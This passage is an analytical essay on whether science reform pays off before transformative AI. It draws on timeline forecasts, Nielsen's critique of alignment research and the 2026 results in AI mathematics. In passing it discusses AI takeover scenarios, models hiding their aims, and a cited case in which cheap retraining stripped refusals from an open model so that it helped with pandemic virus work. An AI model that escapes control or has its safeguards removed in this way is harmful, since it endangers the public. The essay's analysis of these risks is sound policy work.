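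Unpredictability is also a problem for people who want to speed up all of science. If nobody can tell where research will lead, they can't rule out that it will lead somewhere terrible. They have to rely on science's record of doing far more good than harm, and the argument about the time of perils is about whether that will continue.

### Does better science speed up AI?

People who consider AI the greatest danger worry more specifically that science reform might bring powerful AI sooner. Clancy set this worry aside because, as he told 80,000 Hours, AI is "not primarily driven by academic science", whereas universities still make most of the fundamental advances in biology. The transformer fits his description, since it came from Google.

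His own story about computer games is evidence against too sharp a distinction, since AI companies depend on chips, mathematics and data that they didn't create, and on people whom others have trained or inspired. Michael Nielsen reports in *Which Future?* (2026) that Chris Olah and Greg Brockman credit his early-2010s book about neural networks with helping to draw them into the field. Olah became a leading researcher on the inner workings of AI models and Brockman co-founded OpenAI, so the book may have done more for AI than many large grants.

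Some current reforms aim at AI directly. Leading AI companies are partners in the Genesis Mission, and some of its computing power and data probably helps them build better models.

Ordinary reforms would probably speed up AI only slightly, and some, such as registered reports in psychology, would have almost no effect. Suppose that academic research accounts for a tenth of AI progress, and that reform makes academic research 10% faster. AI progress then speeds up by about 1%, and a system that was ten years away arrives about five weeks early. Alignment researchers would lose those five weeks, although academic work on alignment would speed up too. Both inputs are guesses, but the system would still arrive only weeks or months early unless universities matter far more to AI than Clancy thinks.

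Transformative AI would not necessarily be safer if it arrived later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that if developers hold back while hardware keeps improving, they could later use the accumulated hardware to make a sudden leap. Delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, some of which AI might help reduce. A sensible science funder would scrutinize reforms that supply AI companies with computing power, data or engineers, and worry much less about the rest.

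### Nielsen's case against alignment as a goal

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also states the usual view that alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe and is unlikely to backfire. Nielsen, who co-wrote the metascience programme described earlier, thinks much of this research has already backfired.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that deep understanding of nature is always dual use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. The knowledge of quantum mechanics that gave us modern electronics and much of molecular biology also made nuclear weapons possible, and we couldn't have had the benefits without it. A superintelligence would extend our understanding of nature much faster, and Nielsen fears it would find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology capable of killing most of humanity. The recipe would be just as deadly if an obedient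 AI gave it to a murderous cult as if an AI out of human control used it.

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doesn't expect this safeguard to last long. Esvelt's group spent a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available language model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. More recently, the Arc Institute, one of the new private institutes that science reformers admire, released Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. The institute left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants, but Nielsen expects that further training could easily undo that precaution. Gene-therapy developers have a legitimate commercial reason to want a model trained on such viruses. Armies and less careful companies can also build systems without any safeguards.

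He thinks alignment research meanwhile makes AI more profitable. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer. Paul Christiano, one of the guests at GiveWell's 2012 meeting, led its early development. The technique made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped set off the race to build more powerful systems. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016 without such training, quickly learned racial slurs from its users.

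Nielsen calls work of this kind market-supplied safety, because companies will pay for it to sell their products. He doesn't object to it in general. Airlines lose customers and money when aircraft crash, and deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. Markets are much worse at preventing harm that appears slowly or falls on outsiders, as it did with asbestos and air pollution. He expects the worst dangers of AI to be of this kind.

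Nielsen would therefore put extra effort into kinds of safety that companies have little reason to supply. His model is fire protection, on which the United States spent about $273 billion in 2014 while still losing $55 billion to fires. People use building codes, alarms and better materials to limit the damage a lit match can do, rather than trying to invent a match that won't burn down a house. For AI and biology, he wants better defences, new institutions to govern dangerous technology, and monitoring that doesn't give too much power to whoever runs it. One possibility is encryption that lets a company check DNA orders for dangerous sequences without seeing the rest of a customer's design.

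His test for anyone choosing a job is whether the work makes AI companies more powerful or builds ability elsewhere in society. He admits he has no complete plan, but he thinks disasters may suddenly make unrealistic ideas acceptable, so people should have some ready.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a related reason to work on institutions. AI could compress a century of discoveries into a far shorter time, while officials would still think at human speed and meet on the usual schedule. Even during the pandemic, the FDA's timetable reportedly delayed covid vaccines despite the urgency.

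### How defenders of alignment research reply

Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher at the same institute as Nielsen, objected that one superintelligence might dominate the world. Its aims would then decide everything, so alignment would be the goal after all. Nielsen answered in a postscript to his essay that alignment would still be only one part of safety, and a part that companies will always fund well. He also thinks alignment work has probably made a takeover by a single system less likely, while bringing powerful AI closer, and he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated".

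Others point out that an AI might not need any new technology to destroy humanity. If companies put AI in charge of robots, power stations and food supplies, systems with the wrong aims could cut people off from what they need to live, and better virus detectors wouldn't help much. Alignment research addresses this danger directly, and Nielsen agrees that nobody should want AI systems out of control.

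A more ambitious reply is that outside defences only delay harm, whereas an aligned superintelligence could protect people permanently. It could recognise a dangerous line of research early and decline to pursue it until institutions could handle it. But it would also have to stop everyone else's AI from pursuing it, which would require more power than any government now has. That would make Nielsen's question about who controls the aligned system more pressing.

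Nielsen's two main complaints also weaken each other. The more reliably companies would have paid for this kind of alignment work anyway, the less the safety researchers who did it first can have brought powerful AI forward. He could still be right that an additional researcher would do more good elsewhere, but that is a much milder criticism than his belief that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. His criticism also applies mainly to work that makes products easier to sell, and much less to research on problems that customers never notice, such as a model hiding its aims.

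If Nielsen is right that deep understanding is always dual use, speeding up every field also brings dangerous discoveries forward. His argument therefore favours narrower reforms, such as fast grants for detecting new viruses or a government unit that tests which safety rules work. It isn't a reason to move money from alignment to general science reform.

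## Can slow reforms pay off before transformative AI arrives?

One objection to science reform is that most of its benefits may come too late to matter. Funding reforms usually take three to seven years to change research, and a medical reform that nobody has adopted yet could take 20 to 40 years to help patients.

### The deadline argument

Let *b* be the benefit a reform would bring in a given year if transformative AI never came, and *S* the chance that it hasn't come by that year. The reform's expected value is:

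V = (b₁ × S₁) + (b₂ × S₂) + (b₃ × S₃) + … + R

The sum covers every future year, and *R* is the expected value of what the reform contributes after transformative AI arrives. People who call slow reform pointless assume that *S* falls quickly and that *R* is close to zero.

Daniel Kokotajlo has published unusually detailed forecasts that can supply values for *S*. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI progress runs out of control within a few years. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, divides one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by American presidential term. The forecast gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives before January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after, and 24% for any later date. A project therefore has a 72% chance of being in time if it pays off in January 2029, 37% in January 2033, and 24% in January 2037.

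Suppose a donor pays in January 2027 for a reform that takes ten years to work and then brings $10 million of benefits a year for ten years. Without AI, it would bring $100 million in total. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the first year's benefit has a 24% chance of arriving before transformative AI. He gives at least a 10% chance that transformative AI won't arrive until after 2050, so it is reasonable to assume that the chance falls by one percentage point a year, to 15% for the tenth year of benefits. The ten chances add up to 1.95, so the reform is worth $19.5 million, about four-fifths less than it would be without AI.

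The table repeats the sum for other lags, with straight lines between Kokotajlo's dates.

| Lag before benefits begin | Chance that the first year's benefit is in time | Expected value of $100 million in benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 72% | $41 million |
| 6 years | 37% | $26 million |
| 10 years | 24% | $20 million |
| 20 years | 14% | $10 million |

Cutting a reform's lag from ten years to two only doubles its value, because a reform that starts quickly still delivers many of its benefits in the 2030s. Reforms that deliver nearly all their benefits at once, such as a grant programme that funds urgent work this year, lose the least value.

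The loss from a long lag is also smaller than the uncertainty about what reform achieves, since nobody knows whether better institutions would make science 1% or 10% more effective. A reform that takes ten years could therefore do more good than one that takes two, but only if it improved science more than twice as much.

Clancy's model already includes a 2% yearly chance of upheaval, which leaves an 82% chance that the old trends last ten years. For that chance to be as low as Kokotajlo's 24%, the yearly chance of upheaval would have to be about 13%.

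R can make a noticeable difference. If the reform in the example kept a tenth of its usual value after transformative AI arrived, it would recover about $8 million of the $80.5 million lost and be worth nearly $28 million.

### How soon forecasters expect transformative AI

Ord expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo. His median date is 2038, and he gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by early 2029 and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. A standing panel of experts expects a longer wait still, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, there is a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The table shows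 the panel's rough overall chances, which are these percentages multiplied by 80%.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Chance that it hasn't happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental work | 72% in January 2029, 37% in January 2033, 24% in January 2037 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and doubles the speed of progress | 90% in early 2029, 80% in early 2031, 50% in 2038 |
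| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Affordable AI that beats nearly all professionals at non-physical work | 80% in 2039, 60% in 2050, 40% in 2065 |

A ten-year reform that starts in 2027 has a 24% chance of being in time under Kokotajlo's forecast, slightly over 50% under Ord's, and over 80% under the panel's. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since AI could match top experts some years before it becomes transformative.

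Kokotajlo has since moved his median date for AI as good as top experts about a year and a half earlier, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which he wrote with colleagues. In August the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, and an 80% chance by January 2035. A reader commenting on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Kokotajlo's median for matching top experts was by then less than two and a half years away. If that median is right, the 72% chance for January 2029 has fallen to about 50%, and the values in the first table are too high.

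The group changed its forecasts again on 10 November. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this they mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human research team working without AI.

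These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have proposed an international slowdown called Plan A, and they give it, or something similar, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox. The plan would help slow reforms less than the word "slowdown" suggests, because it pauses AI in the mid-2030s, at about the level of top human experts, and the economy in their scenario is already growing at around 85% a year by 2032–33.

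Recent track records favour the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own prediction for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was more optimistic than most. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize until about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one such problem in September 2026.

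The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a similar surprise. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of just over three hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median predictions for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, though they were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill. Todd also notes that most people correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. This matters because a reform's deadline depends on when AI changes the world, which may be well after it gets high test scores.

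Ord gave a reason to expect such a gap in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He compared a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never held a job. It might be the best applicant for any entry-level job but still know too little about Apple's culture and relationships to run the company. He guessed that reaching senior-level competence could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Laboratory biology and clinical trials could be among the slower areas, because even a superintelligence would have to wait for patients to recover.

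A donor who takes both the forecasting record and this gap seriously might give a ten-year reform a 20% to 50% chance of paying off in time. The panel's 80% looks too high given what has happened over the past 18 months.

### Ord's case for slow projects

Ord accepts that transformative AI may arrive very soon and still thinks people should start slow projects. Because informed people disagree so much about the timing, he wants everyone to plan for a wide range of dates. Even Kokotajlo's March forecast, which peaked in 2028, gave only a 27% chance of AI matching top experts by then. Ord warns officials against choosing whichever plausible date suits them. He compares those who do to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them against waiting for certainty, because by the time they have it, only crude emergency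 measures will be left.

Ord's own example of a slow project is a book, which he reckons takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish before it has much influence. He once thought AI was too close for him to write another after *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival. But he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option before allowing for AI would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time after they allow for it.

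Slow projects can also grow. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined. When Allan Dafoe first mentioned "AI governance" to Ord about ten years ago, Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them.

Ord picked these success stories with hindsight, and a fair average would include the organisations founded in 2009 that have since been forgotten. Moreover, his 80% figure is for a five-year project. A science reform with a 20-year lag would not pay off until well after his median date, so by his forecast it would lose more than half its value.

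Ord's advice does help in choosing among slow reforms. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, we don't know who will be president. It may come from companies that don't lead now, and possibly after China has overtaken America in making chips. Projects that rely on the details of today's politics are therefore risky. By that standard, a donor should prefer funding research into which grant procedures work, because any funder can use the results, over a reform that depends on continued interest from the current White House and the NSF's current leaders.

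In the July interview, Ord agreed that work aimed at an early arrival of transformative AI has special advantages, because fewer people do it, it is more concrete, and it prepares for the period when society is least ready. He thinks governments should do more of it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting too heavily on early dates, and he wants them to specialise, with some working on plans for next year and others on plans for 2040.

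A portfolio argument supports funding a kind of project only if the portfolio lacks it. The American and British governments already fund metascience, so a private donor could accept everything Ord says about slow projects and still conclude that the portfolio lacks other slow projects, such as training people to govern AI.

### Which work should come first?

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) compares reasons to do work early with reasons to do it late. Ord's main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade on making self-improving AI safe and then discover that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done too early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

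Other work is worth more when people do it early. A movement heading the wrong way should change course before it spends years and money on the mistake. People who learn skills sooner can use them for longer. Recruitment compounds, and Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement might well bring in a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in stages, with each finished before the next begins, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

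In 2014, the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Ord therefore recommended about a decade of mostly preparatory work, followed by more specific research on the risks. Improving how scientists choose and check research looks a lot like his preparatory work, so his argument gave science reform some support then.

Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038. That date has barely moved since 2014, and about half of the wait is over. If Ord's 2014 argument was right, more of the effort should now go to direct work. It is also much clearer what the dangerous systems look like, so specific research is less likely to address the wrong problems.

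### How much good an effort does in each scenario

The deadline formula accounts for how likely each scenario is, but a donor also needs to know how much difference an effort would make in each one. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for very advanced AI, calls this leverage. Its note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

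For people who want to prevent AI from seizing control, leverage has two parts:

Leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Survival is worth more if a good world follows it, though discussions of timelines usually focus on the reduction in risk. The note estimates when a good world is most likely. Its two authors each guessed four probabilities, assuming that AI doesn't take over: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe ruins civilisation, that enough of the people in charge have decent values, and that society then manages to reflect on those values and combine them well. For 2027, one author's guesses were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to about 21%.

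The same author's results were 27% for 2035 and 14% for 2045. The other author was much gloomier, with 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%, but found the same pattern. On these estimates, a future that begins in 2035 is worth 29% to 54% more than one that begins in 2027, and 58% to 93% more than one that begins in 2045. (The upper figure of 93% looks too high. The first author's listed probabilities for 2045 multiply to 15.7% rather than 14%, which would reduce it to about 75%.)

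The pattern comes from opposing worries about early and late AI. Very early AI would probably improve fast and suddenly, which would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Later AI would give authoritarian governments, especially China's, more time to take the lead, and would leave humanity exposed to engineered diseases and great-power war for more years before superintelligence could help prevent them.

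For someone choosing a job, cutting takeover risk by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario does about as much good as cutting it by one point in the 2035 scenario. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policy experts who already understand the problem can achieve the larger cut in the 2027 scenario, and thinks they should concentrate on that scenario.

The advice for funders is different because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year when there aren't enough trained people to hire. With more time, donors can build organisations and train researchers. They may also have a period when they can pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research while people still control them. The community Forethought has in mind has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates it would be two to six times as large after eight years, although governments and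 other donors would also have had time to fund the best opportunities.

People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups or helping the public reason well, probably have the most leverage if transformative AI is more than ten years away. AI takeover is less likely in that case, so their work is less likely to be wasted. Some institutional reforms belong in this category. For example, a government unit that learns how to test its own policies might help officials respond better to AI in 2040. Faster cancer research would save lives in the meantime but would do little to improve the world after transformative AI arrives.

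Donors still have to multiply leverage under each timeline by that timeline's probability. Even if a grant would do 1.5 times as much good with AI arriving in 2035 as in 2027, the donor should aim at 2027 if that date is more than 1.5 times as likely. Forethought's formula is more useful than its percentages, because Forethought leaves out these probabilities and admits that the same exercise on another day could have put short timelines first.

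### The case for concentrating on the near future

Some people accept that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive but still want most researchers to plan for it to arrive within the next few years. They argue that an early arrival would be more dangerous, because companies and governments will have prepared less, and that fewer people are working on that scenario. They also argue that researchers can plan more precisely for a world that looks like today's.

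They add that urgent work keeps much of its value if AI comes late, while slow work is worth little if AI comes soon. Suppose an urgent project does 10 units of good if AI comes soon and 6 if it comes late, and a slow project does 0 and 12. With even odds, the urgent project has an expected value of 8 units and the slow one 6. The slow project wins only if the chance that AI comes late is above 62.5%. These numbers are invented, but alignment research often does stay useful if AI comes late. A better way to detect deception in today's models may still help in 2038, and the people who developed it will have another decade of experience.

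Michael Dickens is pessimistic even about many urgent projects. Solving alignment would leave other problems, such as deliberate misuse of AI, permanent mass unemployment, the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, and people's gradual loss of influence over their institutions. Dickens argues that ordinary research won't solve these within a decade. Some resemble philosophical questions that people have made little progress on in 300 years, and failing to solve even one could be catastrophic.

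Dickens would rather look for ways to make solutions to all these problems more likely. Governments could pause frontier AI development, or companies could stop at AI of roughly human ability and use it to work on the remaining problems. Researchers could also try to make later systems unusually good at philosophy. He prefers a pause, though he doubts anyone can achieve it.

If he is right about the difficulty, general science reform would help even less with these problems. If research ran 10% faster, researchers would do 11 years' work in ten years, which hardly helps with a question that would take a century to answer.

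Dickens expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at moral philosophy. Developers can train a model on tasks where they can tell good answers from bad ones, but philosophers can't agree on which of their answers are good. AI could therefore become very powerful before it offers any trustworthy help with moral questions. This is a reply to the objection that if people could eventually answer such questions, AI of human ability could too, and much sooner.

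A pause would also give slow reforms more time. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, a four-year pause starting now would raise a ten-year reform's chance of being in time from 24% to 37%. For a committed science reformer who expects transformative AI soon, campaigning for a pause might therefore be one of the better ways to protect the reform.

### Could AI finish the slow work?

Defenders of slow research say it doesn't have to be finished when transformative AI arrives. People could leave data, methods and half-answered questions, and AI systems could continue the research from there.

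Ord's view of mathematics gives this some support. There are infinitely many true mathematical statements and most are dull, so someone has to choose which ones are worth proving. In July he told Wiblin that it wasn't clear AI could make that choice. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, as Todd reports, but people had posed those problems and decided they mattered. If donors can later hire as many AI researchers as they can pay for, a good list of questions could guide a great deal of their work.

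This guidance adds to R in the deadline formula only if people produce it before AI needs it and AI couldn't easily produce it alone. A three-year project to publish a field's failed experiments would probably meet both conditions. It would be ready in January 2030, when Kokotajlo's March forecast leaves about a 63% chance that AI hasn't yet matched top experts, and AI can't recover results from discarded notebooks. A 20-year campaign to change how universities promote people would produce very little that AI systems doing research could use, since they won't need promotions.

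Even good guidance may not stay useful for long. An AI system that meets Lifland and colleagues' definition of a superhuman researcher would presumably choose most technical questions better than the people who wrote the list. It might still need people to say what they want from the answers, because that depends on human preferences as well as skill.

### Alignment research has a deadline too

Reformers can also point out that human alignment research will go out of date. Ord defines transformative AI partly as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, so he treats its arrival as the deadline for alignment. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, a student who begins training in January 2027 and produces important alignment results six years later has a 37% chance of being in time, the same as a science reform with a six-year lag.

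But a science reform brings benefits year after year, most of which stop when AI takes over the research, whereas a finished alignment method is most valuable when transformative AI arrives, so it only has to be ready by then. The student's results therefore keep 37% of their value, while the six-year reform in the first table keeps 26%. An alignment project that takes a few months loses very little of its value.

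Early alignment work has a different weakness if transformative AI arrives late, because a method for controlling today's language models could be useless for whatever replaces them by 2045. This is Ord's nearsightedness problem. Short projects suffer less from it too, since researchers can change direction as the technology changes.

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, people may have only about a year in which they do better alignment research than AI. Long training programmes would then be nearly as hard to justify as slow science reforms. A funder who believed this might do more good with one kind of science reform, a grant scheme that pays experienced alignment researchers within weeks, than with new doctoral places in alignment.

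## If AI does the research, do scientific institutions still matter?

A reform that arrives in time can still do little good if AI systems have taken over the work it improves. Something close to this happened in mathematics in 2026.

### A year of AI mathematics

On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated papers with solutions to 372 open problems from nearly every branch of mathematics. It had given its agents 4,000 problems, so they succeeded on about one in eleven. They solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the average solution used about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.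 Even if all 4,000 attempts cost $1,000 each, the total would be $4 million, which is what 16 standard NIH grants pay out in a year.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He worked with the company's Claude models and says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week before the release, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

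These two announcements were part of a much larger wave. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. AI did more than find counterexamples, which made up a smaller share of its results than of human ones. Theoretical computer science, which also relies on proofs, has seen similar progress in recent months.

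This is the best evidence that AI could make science reform pointless. Grant panels, lotteries and golden tickets exist because good researchers are scarce and someone has to choose which ideas get their time. When an attempt costs $1,000, a funder can try all 4,000 problems and skip the panel. Referees also matter less if a computer can check the argument. OpenAI's agents didn't need the grant process, so a reformer who had spent the past decade speeding it up for mathematicians would not have helped them.

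### Could the same happen in laboratories?

Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". AI could test many questions in chemistry and biology if robots can run the experiments. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories, and the NSF has put $100 million towards a national network of them. If these laboratories became cheap and versatile, an AI system could design an experiment in the evening and have the result by morning.

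Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most detailed argument that AI would greatly speed up biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. They would run the research and direct the experiments as well as analysing the data. He guesses that biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

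Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as CRISPR, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent is the main limit on progress in biology, so much more talent could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

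Some of his evidence supports the reformers instead. He notes that the scientific community often delays discoveries for years by failing to support promising work, and gives the example of the inventor of mRNA vaccines, who already had the idea and needed backing. Cautious committees would delay AI's good ideas in the same way, however many there were, if they still controlled the laboratories and the money for experiments.

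### What mathematics still needed

Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) recounts that a day later two organisations, the Lean FRO (focused research organisation) and the Mathlib Initiative, said they had full confidence in it. Mathlib is a large shared library of theorems that Lean has already checked. Even in the field where AI has gone furthest, people could trust the result quickly because others had spent years building tools for checking proofs, partly through an institution that science reformers promoted.

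People can trust a proof without understanding it. Others soon cut the code to 300,000 lines, which is still far too long to read for pleasure or instruction. Alexander Levi describes in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* a project on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog to turn the code into text that people can follow. After OpenAI announced an earlier result in September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, warned that AI companies risked closing off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed their letter.

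The way mathematicians earn credit makes this worse. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide, after he had left academia to found a start-up. He hoped a younger mathematician would write out the proof, but he now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's reason to do so, because the credit was gone. AI companies have claimed hundreds of results this way in a few months. Departments could respond by hiring and promoting people who explain proofs well, but that is one of the slow reforms.

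Human understanding may not matter much for practical progress. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he expects that some uses would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, but he adds that people could leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. If AI proves good at both, new technology won't depend on human understanding, though that understanding will still be worth having for its own sake.

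### How a bottleneck changes the value of reform

Most sciences have to deal with the physical world. Take a ten-year project in which people spend six years at a desk (reading, planning, coding, analysing and writing) and four years on experiments, trials and approvals. If AI does the desk work 20 times faster, the project takes:

6/20 + 4 = 4.3 years

That is 2.3 times as fast as before. A system that did the desk work instantly would be barely faster, because the other four years would remain.

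If a reform halved those four years, perhaps by giving scientists quicker access to equipment or simplifying trials, the project with AI would take 0.3 + 2 = 2.3 years, 4.3 times as fast as the original. Without AI, the same reform would cut the project from ten years to eight, making it only 1.25 times as fast.

The reform saves two years per project with or without AI, but that saving raises output more when projects are short. Over a century, a laboratory that ran such projects one after another would finish 10 with neither improvement, 12.5 with the reform alone, about 23 with AI alone, and about 43 with both. The reform therefore adds 2.5 projects without AI and about 20 with it.

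Reforms to desk work lose almost all their value once AI does that work. A campaign to shorten grant applications would have looked good in 2012, but it becomes nearly useless when software writes them. Without AI, halving the six years of desk work would save three years, a bigger saving than halving the laboratory work would bring. With AI, it would save less than two months.

This changes the deadline argument, which depends on a reform's value after transformative AI, *R*, being close to zero. For a reform that speeds up trials, *R* could be larger than the reform's value before AI, as long as patients still have to take part in trials. But this holds only if AI doesn't shorten the four years. If AI and robots did everything 20 times faster, the project would take six months and the reform would save five weeks.

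### How much can AI speed up experiments and trials?

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his group spent most of a decade finding out how certain superbugs pass on resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before publishing the answer, he put the question to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's AI agent for researchers. Two days later, it had produced five possible explanations and ranked his group's first. Gary Peltz of Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two and Co-Scientist picked three. In live human liver cells, neither of his drugs worked, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring.

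Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) uses both stories to argue that ideas are becoming easier to produce while testing them remains slow and expensive. Penadés would have saved years by starting with the right hypothesis, but he would still have had to show that it was right. Peltz's drugs need trials in people. DeepMind accepts that automated laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive and are at an early stage. Cells also take time to grow, even when AI designs the experiment. The company wants governments to pay for more laboratory capacity, open up existing facilities and make public data usable by AI agents. Because DeepMind sells AI, it has an interest in some of this spending, but this also makes it more credible when it admits that AI has sped up testing much less than producing ideas.

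Amodei agrees that there is a limit to how fast biological research can go. Many experiments build on earlier ones and have to wait for their results, so he doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year. He is more optimistic about clinical trials, which are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a huge trial to detect such a small effect. As a rule, doubling the size of an effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. Regulators approved the covid mRNA vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. If AI produces drugs that work very well, he expects development to take about a year from start to finish.

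No AI-designed drug has yet moved nearly that fast. The most advanced is rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with generative AI. Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the last and largest stage before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Kokotajlo's March forecast implies a roughly 40% chance that AI will match top human experts before then. Rentosertib shows that testing a drug can still take years after AI finds it, though one drug for a slowly progressing disease can't refute Amodei's prediction about much better AI.

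Shorter trials would also ease a problem that Williams and colleagues studied in cancer drugs, which is that patent rules steer firms away from slow-acting drugs. If drug firms use AI to find ten times as many candidates, those rules will harm patients more than they do now.

### Does AI have to automate everything?

In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy explains the economics using a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, invention consists of a very large number of tasks, and inventors have to complete all of them. Each step of progress takes twice as much work as the one before. The number of human inventors grows by 0.7% a year, so without automation each step takes a century.

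Now suppose machines take over 2.3% of the remaining human tasks every year. The people who did those tasks move to the ones that still need people, so each of these gets about 3% more labour a year (2.3% + 0.7%). That labour doubles every 23 years, so progress takes a step that often instead of once a century. But progress doesn't accelerate, even when machines do 99% of the work. Growth takes off only when they do all of it, because a richer economy can then build more machines, which make it richer still.

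The model assumes that people can't skip a task or replace it with another. If a laboratory could make the same discovery with far fewer experiments and far more analysis, AI could speed up the discovery almost as much as if it did the experiments too. Clancy thinks a large share of research tasks can't be replaced this way.

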